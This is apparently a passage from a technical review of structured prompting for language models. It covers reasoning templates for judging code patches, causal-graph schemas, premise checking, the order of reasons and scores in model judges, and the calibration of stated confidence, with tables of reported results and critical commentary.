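| Difficult patch pairs (170) | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 → 28.2 |
| Patch against correct patch (200) | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.8 |
| Patch against correct patch (200) | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 → 43.2 |
| Finding faults, small programs (43) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 72.1% | not given |
| Finding faults, larger sample (90) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not given |
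| Finding faults, larger sample (90) | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not given |
| Questions about code (15) | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |
| Questions about code (15) | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 → 25.3 |

The improvement was consistent for Opus but not for Sonnet, although Ugare and Chandra call it consistent. On the larger sample of faults, Sonnet did slightly worse with the template on all six reported measures. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. Opus's 4.5-point gain on that sample represents four bugs. The evidence for the template is strongest for judging patches, where the samples were larger and both models improved.

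### Whether the agent can skip cases

According to the paper's abstract, with this method "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". The remaining errors contradict this. When Ugare and Chandra examined the mistakes that Opus made with the template on the 200 patches, they found three main causes:

- The agent assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, despite the instructions.
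- It guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names when it could not see their source code.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

The first two are unsupported claims, and the first also involves skipped cases. On the difficult pairs, the agent also often missed relevant code paths or some of the conditions a test checked.

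Prompting an agent for a trace does not guarantee that it will produce one. Constrained decoding could force the agent to fill in the "because" field, but the agent could still enter a plausible guess instead of a real trace. An external program could check more, such as whether the agent had opened every function it cited.

An agent can also complete a template and still reach a wrong answer. In one example, an agent had to decide whether a program needed a check for an empty directory name. It traced five functions and found a case in which the name could be empty. But it missed that later code already handled this case, so it wrongly concluded that the check was necessary.

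Ugare and Chandra scored only the final verdicts on patches, because checking every step would require expert review, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often the traces were complete or true.

### Extra steps as a rival explanation

On the difficult pairs, the agent took 2.8 times as many steps with the template as without it, so the template might help simply because the model reads and computes more before it answers.

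Other results suggest that how the agent uses its steps matters, as well as how many it takes. On the 200 patches, Opus scored 86.0% in a single call without tools, 87.0% when it explored the code for about 20 steps with the ordinary prompt, and 93.0% with the template and about 38 steps. The first 19 or so extra steps added one point, and the next 18, taken with the template, added six. However, Sonnet gained 4.5 points from exploration alone, and no condition made either model take 38 steps without the template.

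Ugare and Chandra also tested the template on fault-finding by giving Opus all the relevant code at once, with no exploration. Its score rose from 55.6% to 63.9% with the template. Longer reasoning could explain this gain, though extra searching cannot. The gain is also only three bugs out of 36, judging by the percentages.

Three further controls would help to separate the explanations.

| Control | If extra computation is responsible | If gathering evidence is responsible |
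|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, but the agent must take 28 steps | Most of the gain appears | The gain appears only if the steps reach the relevant code |
| Template, with a limit of 10 steps | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain survives if the agent opens the right files first |
| Ordinary prompt plus an instruction to read the definition of every function called, with steps held equal | Little changes | Most of the gain appears |

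For tasks without tools, an experimenter could replace the template's content with filler of the same length. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) builds such filler from sentences like "Let me think about this carefully."

Asking for more reasoning does not reliably help. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tested prompts that asked GPT-5-Nano to put 248 resource-allocation problems into mathematical form. The basic prompt, which already included a template, scored 49.2%. Asking for extra reasoning raised the score to 50.0%, a gain of two problems, as did asking for a second pass. Explicit warnings lowered the score to 45.7%.

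### Writing out a causal graph

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, included some of the controls that are missing from the code study. They used Corr2Cause, a set of questions that state which variables are correlated or independent and then make a causal claim. Several causal graphs may fit the same data, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them:

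answer = yes ⇔ the claim holds in every graph D that fits the data

Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. Under the standard assumptions, C must be their common effect. If instead A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known, C could be an intermediate step from A to B or from B to A, or a common cause of both. By the rule above, the claim that A causes B would then be false, even though it is true in one of these three causal graphs.

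In the first of two turns, the model fills in a schema that lists the variables, which pairs are directly connected and which are not, the common effects, the arrows whose direction is certain and the connections whose direction remains open. This separates what the data establish from what would be an assumption. In the second turn, the model checks the claim against its own graph.

The table shows F1 scores for correct "yes" answers on 1,162 questions, each from a single run.

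| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One turn, with detailed instructions for causal analysis | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| One turn, with instructions that refer to the graph but do not require one | not tested | 74.5 |
| Two turns, with the analysis written in prose | 67.6 | not tested |
| Two turns, with the graph written in the schema | 86.4 | 85.7 |

Like the detailed prose condition in *Capacity, Not Format*, the prose version tests whether the content helps without the schema. It made the model answer "yes" too readily, raising false positives from 27 to 71. Neither an extra turn of analysis nor the wording of the instructions can therefore explain the gain from the graph. In three further pairs of runs on Qwen3.5-27B, the graph raised the score by 4.0 to 12.8 points, or 9.0 on average.

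The two prompts differed in several ways at once. The graph version combined a schema, particular field names and instructions for reading the graph, which Sun and colleagues did not test separately. The baseline prompt also left out a condition from the rule for finding common effects. This omission probably doesn't explain the gain, because the one-turn prompt that referred to the graph reused the structured instructions and did no better than the baseline.

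The form was of little use without instructions for causal analysis. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with a minimal request, the score fell to 36.2, far below the baseline. Removing constrained decoding instead lowered the score to 76.9, largely because the model produced a usable graph for only 74.5% of questions, down from 97.2%. Enforcing a format improved accuracy here because the second turn depended on the output of the first.

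Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model built the graph. On 128 questions, giving the model correct graphs raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and all of the improvement came from six questions for which it had produced no usable graph. In tests with substituted graphs, discussed in a later section, the model generally followed the graph it received.

The gains were smaller for models that already did well (3.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.0 for Gemma-4-31B), and they also depended on the task. On StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning, two versions of GPT-5.6 both scored over 99% when they answered directly from the story. Their scores fell to 83.1% and 71.4% with a graph as the intermediate step, and to 70.6% and 19.4% with prose. On family relationships in CLUTRR, the graph scores were 17.8% and 22.2%, far below the 70.6% and 55.0% with prose. Even with correct graphs,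 accuracy was only 34%, because the models still had to work out how several relationships combine.

### A template inside a longer prompt

A template that works alone may stop working when a developer adds it to a larger set of instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* tests this with a single question, which asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

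In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always recommended walking when it had no system prompt. A ten-line prompt containing the STAR template (Situation, Task, Action, Result) raised its score to 17 out of 20. In the "Task" field, the model states what the person needs to accomplish, which may make the unstated requirement explicit. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same prompt with thinking off and answered correctly all 100 times.

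The follow-up also placed the template inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The paper attributes these scores to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to state its conclusion first. In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, and then recommended driving.

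Conclusion-first instructions are a plausible cause, but the other responses only partly support this explanation. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the only problem had been that the template came too late, some of them should have mentioned this after the wrong answer. The prompt also recommended 30 to 60 words for most answers, which may have left too little room for the four parts. The results with the second profile fit the conclusion-first explanation better, because seven responses mentioned the requirement but only two of these recommended driving.

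The experiment changed the prompt's length, the model's role, the word limit and the instructions about order all at once. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a design that could help separate their effects. It compares a basic prompt with versions that add generic rules, and with another that adds guidance written to avoid conflict with the task. For the car wash question, one version could keep the 60 lines but remove the word limit and the instruction to lead with specifics, while another could add only those two to the ten-line prompt. The car wash experiment used one question and one family of models, so it shows that a template can fail in a longer prompt but not how often.

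### Checking the premises of a question

A user's question can contain a false assumption. For example, "Is penicillin safe for treating my shellfish allergy symptoms?" presupposes that penicillin treats allergy symptoms. A common remedy is to have the model list the question's assumptions and check each one before answering.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods of this kind improve responses to questions with false premises but worsen responses to ordinary questions. They scored responses from 1 to 5. For a false premise, a high score meant that the model identified and corrected it. For an ordinary question, it meant that the model did not try to correct something true. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions and found false premises in about 13%, which gives an overall score of

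V = 0.13 × V_false + 0.87 × V_true

With these weights, a loss of 0.3 points on ordinary questions cancels a gain of two points on questions with false premises. Answering directly scored best overall, and asking the model to identify false premises first scored worst.

These weights give both kinds of error equal importance, which may be wrong in medicine, where following a false premise can be dangerous. False premises may also be more common there. The score for ordinary questions measures unnecessary corrections rather than whether the answer was right.

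To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave models correctly extracted premises and asked whether each was true. The table shows some results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Evidence | Cancer: false premises rejected | Cancer: true premises accepted | General facts: false premises rejected | General facts: true premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| None, with reasoning | 98% | 22% | 92% | 72% |
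| All passages | 98% | 25% | 95% | 66% |
| All passages, with reasoning | 96% | 13% | 97% | 51% |
| Web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Web search, with reasoning | 98% | 21% | 94% | 76% |

Gemini rejected nearly all the false premises but also most of the true ones about cancer. Smaller models did this even more, and one accepted only 7% of the true cancer premises. Reasoning lowered Gemini's acceptance of true premises in all eight comparisons, though one of them differed by only a single item. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tended to reject whatever they could not verify. A template that makes a model examine every assumption could therefore lower accuracy if the model is bad at judging them.

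Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, found that looking up a question's premises in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about entities and the relations between them, exposed false premises more reliably than asking the model. When they asked GPT-4o-mini whether a question contained a false premise, it detected 44% of the false premises and raised a false alarm on 27% of the other questions. With their best lookup method, it detected 94% and raised a false alarm on about 1%.

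A further test compared a general warning that a question might contain a false premise with a definite note that it did, added only when the lookup had found one. The warning raised accuracy in two of six models, lowered it in two and left two unchanged, while the note raised it in all six. For Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.7% with the warning but rose to 95.2% with the note. However, these were yes/no questions, and "no" was the correct answer whenever the premise was false, so the note practically revealed the answer. The result therefore reflects the quality of the lookup more than the models' ability to use checked premises.

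A model may also fail to correct a premise that it can recognize as false. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside a routine request such as help with a thesis. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10.0% within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%. Depending on the model, it failed to correct 19% to 90% of the claims within a task that it had corrected when they were presented alone.

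The requests included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so some of the models may have been following that instruction. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of each request. They report that getting a model to comply typically took one to four attempts, which suggests that the rates for a single request would be lower.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the false claim produced almost the same internal representation and a similar level of surprise in both settings. Chen and colleagues infer that the model detects the error in both but does not act on it within a task. An ordinary instruction to check facts helped only a little. It raised Qwen's correction rate from zero to 20.5% on 134 claims that Qwen had left uncorrected, while Llama 3.1 8B's rate on the same claims went from 39.6% to 38.1%. Directly changing Qwen's internal state raised its correction rate to 58.2% but lowered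 its accuracy on a set of exam questions from 77.6% to 61.0%.

A separate "assumptions" field might help here, because the model could write objections there without breaking the template. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Direct tests of listing assumptions

Few experiments directly test prompts that require a model to list its own assumptions. The code template includes premises but combines them with traces and counterexamples, and STAR has no field for assumptions. Fact-and-Reflection prompting, which has the model state relevant facts before the answer, is mainly a method for improving confidence estimates, which a later section covers. None of these studies keeps the reasoning the same and changes only whether a statement appears under "facts" or "assumptions", so the effect of the labels themselves is unknown.

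*The Severance Problem* (2026) comes closest to testing such labels. It gives a model a schema that names six aspects of the user's personal situation and marks what is unknown. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 on 10 profiles and 30 scenarios, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. One variation replaced the six names with neutral labels such as "SLOT_1", and another kept the names only as a plain list, without the "unknown" marks. Both reduced the model's awareness of missing information only modestly, whereas removing the schema altogether reduced it sharply. A plain list of things to consider may therefore provide most of the benefit of a formal template, at least in making a model acknowledge what it does not know.

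## Grading by models: reasons before or after the score

Several of the experiments above used one language model, usually called a model judge, to grade another's output, for example to score the quality of writing in LaTeX. A judge may score one text at a time (pointwise scoring), score two texts in the same prompt (pairwise scoring) or only pick the better of two (pairwise ranking). Developers use judges to compare models, filter responses and supply rewards during training, because human graders are slow and expensive.

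Reasoning before answering helps most with calculation, and grading often involves none. A model rating the fluency of a summary has no intermediate results to track. But if it lists four faults before choosing a score, those faults are in its context, and it may score the summary lower than if it had scored first. The list might correct a hasty score or give trivial faults too much weight.

Even one earlier rating can influence a later one. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated the overall quality of explanations of why a request had failed. When the prompt first asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the quality ratings distinguished explanations that would help the person from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the prompt asked only about quality, the AUROC was 0.89. The earlier question helped here, but *RPC-Bench*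 (2026) recommends rating each criterion separately because one odd score can affect the others.

### A shift in scores

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) ran an early test of order in *LLM as a Scorer*. They had four GPT models rate 25 sets of model-written dialogues, each with problems such as repetition or contradiction, from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). gpt-4-0613 gave a mean score of 5.34 when the JSON format put the reasons first and 3.26 when it put the score first, close to the 3.13 it gave without any reasons. A later version, gpt-4-1106, scored about the same in both orders (7.54 and 7.69).

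The prompt also contained special rules, such as giving the number of issues priority over their impact. In a further test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell without these rules and the differences between the orders shrank. This may be because a judge can apply a rule about the number of issues more easily once it has listed them.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments, and a shift in the mean score alone can't show which order is more accurate.

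| Dialogue set | Human raters | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The reasons-first judge's mean score is exactly right, but its scores don't distinguish the sets. The score-first judge rates every set two points too low but ranks them correctly. That is enough to choose the best of three chatbots, but not to reject every dialogue rated above 6.

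Other changes to a judge's prompt also tend to affect scores more than accuracy or rankings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a classification task, but design choices rarely affected accuracy. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), different prompts changed the scale of the scores for mathematical solutions, but the resulting rankings correlated above 0.9.

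### Both orders against human ratings

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rate summaries and dialogue responses using both orders, and compared its ratings with human ones. Each ChatGPT rating was the average of 20 samples. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between the model's ratings and the human ones.

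| Quality rated | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency with source | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Dialogue: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Dialogue: coherence | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Dialogue: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
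| Dialogue: use of given facts | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Giving reasons before the score produced the higher correlation in seven of eight comparisons, but Chiang and Lee did not find it significantly better than giving the score first. On Kendall's τ, which compares only rankings, each order did better on two of the four summary qualities. For dialogue, the published τ values are identical for both orders on all four qualities, which looks like a copying error.

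Asking for reasons either before or after the score worked better than asking for the score alone. As with the later justifications that Sin and colleagues studied, an explanation written after the score cannot influence it, but asking for one in advance can. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones.

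Part of the gain did not come from giving reasons. Removing the words "score only" from the prompt raised the correlation for seven of the eight qualities, even though ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number. Asking for the score first did better than this unrestricted prompt on only four qualities, while asking for reasons first did better on seven. This suggests that writing the reasons first helped this judge, though the paper does not test that comparison for significance.

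These results come from a single model from 2023, and newer judges may respond differently to order, as gpt-4-1106 did in the dialogue study.

### How reasoning narrows the scores

Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Software normally keeps only the likeliest one (the mode), but it can also calculate the mean:

mean score = Σₖ k × p(k)

Suppose a judge gives each of two responses a 7 with probability 60%, and otherwise gives the first an 8 and the second a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie on that measure. Their mean scores are 7.4 and 6.2, which shows that the judge favours the first response.

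In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two readings with and without a brief explanation before the judgment. They used pairs of responses for which human annotations already showed which was better. The table shows results on RewardBench, one of their two datasets. Each cell gives the figure with the explanation, then the figure without it. The spread is the average standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1.

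| Judge and task | Spread | Accuracy, likeliest judgment | Accuracy, mean judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 → 0.103 | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise scoring | 0.060 → 0.101 | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% |
| GPT-4o, pairwise ranking | 0.002 → 0.065 | 88.4% → 89.7% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise ranking | 0.215 → 0.318 | 68.9% → 58.9% | 74.2% → 68.6% |

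Reasoning before scoring or ranking narrowed the spread in every case. Across four judges and both datasets, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When they used the mean, judges that scored texts did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. In pairwise ranking, however, the three smaller judges needed the reasoning. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the second dataset, MT-Bench.

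The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score mainly because it breaks ties. When Llama scored without reasoning, the two responses' most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. On those pairs the mean was right 69% of the time, which adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the judge committing itself to one line of reasoning. In the notation used earlier, with A now the score, the variance has two parts:

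Var(A | Q) = E_R[Var(A | Q, R)] + Var_R(E[A | Q, R])

When a judge model writes its reasons first, the uncertainty in its score has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains once the reasons are written, and the second is the variation between the scores that different reasons would lead to. A single response doesn't show the second part, but sampling many responses and averaging their scores would take it into account. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but Chiang and Lee averaged 20 responses, which may be one reason reasoning first did well in their experiment.

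A judge that scores before explaining should spread its probability across a wider range of scores than one that explains first, because it has not yet written any reasons. Developers need the judge's token probabilities to use that spread directly, and many commercial models do not provide them.

### Consistency with and without explanations

Researchers can also test a judge without human labels by checking whether its verdicts fit together. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 models 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compared all 15 pairs of answers twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. They calculated two figures for each question:

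- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ, so that swapping the answers changes the verdict.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

IPI and TOV largely measure the same fault. Each unstable pair needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 × IPI. For Qwen3-30B without explanations, that minimum is 9.74 and the measured TOV is 9.78, so circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add almost nothing.

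In the main experiment, the judges wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. In a second run, they were prompted to give only the verdict. The table shows IPI (lower is better) on the harder set, where the same model wrote all six answers and they were similar in quality.

| Judge | Explanation first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.415 | 0.550 |
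| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.467 | 0.349 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges become less consistent without explanations, while some of the strongest stay as consistent or improve. The results for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model, also improved. DeepSeek-V3, supposedly the stronger judge, was less consistent than Qwen3-30B when both gave explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before its visible output, so it still reasoned when asked for only the verdict. On the easier set, where the answers came from six models of very different ability, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without explanations.

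Judges may be inconsistent partly because they apply different criteria to each pair. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write a rubric once per question and reuse it for every pair, IPI fell by 16.1%. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The judge first writes notes with quotations from the source, then scores each text using only those notes, which it cannot edit. A fault missing from the notes therefore cannot affect the score.

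A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that called every pair a tie would have perfect IPI and TOV scores. Across the 13 models, more consistent judges made fewer errors, but this doesn't show that changing a judge's prompt to make it more consistent also makes it more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators hardly agreed with one another on at least one criterion, so their average was a noisy standard.

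### Verdicts forced into the first token

Constrained decoding can make a judge give its verdict first even when it would otherwise have started by reasoning. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured the effect on five small open judges with thinking turned off. The prompt asked for a single character, but three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs in a set of mostly technical questions.

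On 924 such pairs, swapping the two responses changed the judge's verdict in 89.7% of cases when the verdict was forced, and in 47.5% when the judge could write freely first. In all but two of the 829 forced reversals, the judge had picked whichever response came first. Accuracy hardly changed, differing by less than a point in seven of ten test conditions, because these judges were close to guessing on the difficult pairs either way.

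Judges that opened with a verdict sometimes went on to argue for the other response, on up to 5.5% of pairs depending on the model. In these cases, software that stops at the first token records the verdict that the judge abandoned. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used software to infer verdicts from judges' written reasons. The inferred verdict matched the stated one 86.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.7% for human graders. The mismatches for human graders suggest that some of the models' mismatches are probably software errors too.

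### Which order suits which task

Some grading requires calculation, such as checking a proof or a program. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with thinking on and off. Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, but had little effect or reduced accuracy on safety and knowledge questions. In the cases they read, thinking helped when the judge had to verify steps and hurt when it introduced irrelevant considerations. A judge should therefore reason before giving a verdict on work that needs checking.

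A small judge model choosing between two responses should probably also reason first, because Llama and Prometheus ranked pairs so badly without reasoning. Training may reduce this need. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reasoning gave Qwen3 judges a clear advantage before fine-tuning and a much smaller one afterwards. The paper measured the judges' agreement with another model, gpt-oss-120b, rather than with people.

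For scoring fluency, tone or general quality, the score can come first, with an optional explanation after it, if the developer can read the token probabilities and use them to calculate a mean score. Without those probabilities, the evidence does not clearly favour either order, and Chiang and Lee suggest sampling some ratings in each order and averaging them. Whichever order developers choose, they need to use it for every system they compare, because a change like the one in gpt-4-0613 would move a system's score by two points even if its dialogues stayed the same.

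## Effects on confidence and calibration

Developers often add a "confidence" field to a schema for the model to rate its own answers, so that a person or a program can check the ones it is least sure of. This works only if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate

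ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. Suppose a model answers ten timetable questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
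| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The model's average confidence is 74% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 0.14. The expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.14 because the model is not underconfident in any bin. The ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap, and it would be larger if the model were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

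### Calibration and ranking

If the model had said "60%" ten times, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which four answers were wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers in the table form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in eight, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 ≈ 0.63. With "60%" every time, all the pairs would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

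Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several ways. One method gave an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.508. Another had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797, so its confidence was far more useful for finding errors.

A model can become more accurate while its calibration worsens. Suppose better reasoning raises the score on the timetable questions from six to seven, but the stated confidence is now 95% every time. The ECE rises from 0.14 to 0.25. Finlay and colleagues observed this when they rewarded the 30-billion-parameter model only for correct answers. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but its ECE worsened from 0.137 to 0.162 and its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528. On trivia questions, which were not in the training, accuracy rose by about five points and ECE rose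 from 0.298 to 0.418. The reward is the same whether the stated confidence is 50% or 100%, so it does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

### Confidence before reasoning and after the answer

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues point out that these are estimates of different things. With Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer, they are:

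- before reasoning: P(correct | Q), the chance that the model will solve the problem
- after the answer: P(correct | Q, R, A), the chance that this particular answer is right

Suppose a model solves a problem on six attempts out of ten. Before reasoning, the best confidence estimate it can give is 60% on every attempt, because the attempt has not happened yet. After answering, it would ideally give an estimate near 100% on the six successful attempts and near zero on the other four. A developer can use the early estimate to help decide whether to send the question to a stronger model or look something up first, and the later one to help decide whether to accept the answer.

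Finlay and colleagues trained models to state an early and a later confidence figure. They rewarded the early figure for matching the share of sampled attempts that succeeded, and the later figure for matching whether the current attempt had succeeded. In a control run, they swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the swap raised the larger model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.028 to 0.024. On each of three question sets unlike the training problems, the swap raised ECE for both models. These scores are for the later figure only, so they support training it on the correctness of the individual answer but don't show how well the early figure predicts success.

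*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two positions in models without such training. Each model was first told to estimate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. It then answered the problem and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the results for two commercial models, with the figure from before answering listed first.

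| Model and subject | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual recall | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual recall | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 |

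Confidence stated after answering was usually more accurate than confidence stated beforehand, though Kale calls the improvements generally modest. Kale reports the largest improvements in mathematics, where working through a calculation reveals difficulties that the question alone does not. But that result depends heavily on Claude's AUROC. GPT-5.4's ECE improved more in logic than in mathematics, and the average improvement in ECE across five open models was slightly larger for factual recall than for mathematics.

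The two prompts also differed in wording. Only the first asked the model to consider the number of steps and possible ways to fail, so position may not explain the whole difference. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of the total. A strong model gets far more than 65% of easy school problems right, so its overconfidence in ordinary use would probably be smaller than these figures suggest.

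The open models' internal states contained better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence did. Kale trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer was right. On factual recall, the classifiers' expected calibration error was lower than that of the stated confidence by 0.18 before the answer and 0.17 after it.

### Where stated confidence comes from

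When a model is asked for its confidence after answering, it might assess the answer then, or it might already have done so while answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for this assessment inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model, using mostly trivia questions. Their prompt gave the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. At the line break, the model has read the answer but not the request, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the model was asked for one.

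They found such a signal and tested whether the model used it:

- Pushing the internal state at the line break towards "high confidence" or "low confidence" moved the later rating in the same direction. Doing this one token further on had no effect.
- Scrambling the model's view of the answer dropped its rating to the lowest level. Restoring only the original state at the line break brought part of the confidence back.
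- Copying the state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- With a short prompt, preventing the model from looking back at the line break when it gave its rating changed the rating in about 21% of trials. Preventing it from looking back at the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition.

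The effects at the line break after the answer appeared in earlier layers of the network than those at the point where the model gives the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model gathers confidence from the answer tokens, stores it just after the answer and reads it out later. The stored signal reflects more than the answer's token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the state at the line break.

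Restoring or blocking this one position had only partial effects, so other routes probably contribute. The main experiments prevented the model from reasoning in writing. In Magistral Small, which reasons before answering, the restoring and copying tests gave similar results, but the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

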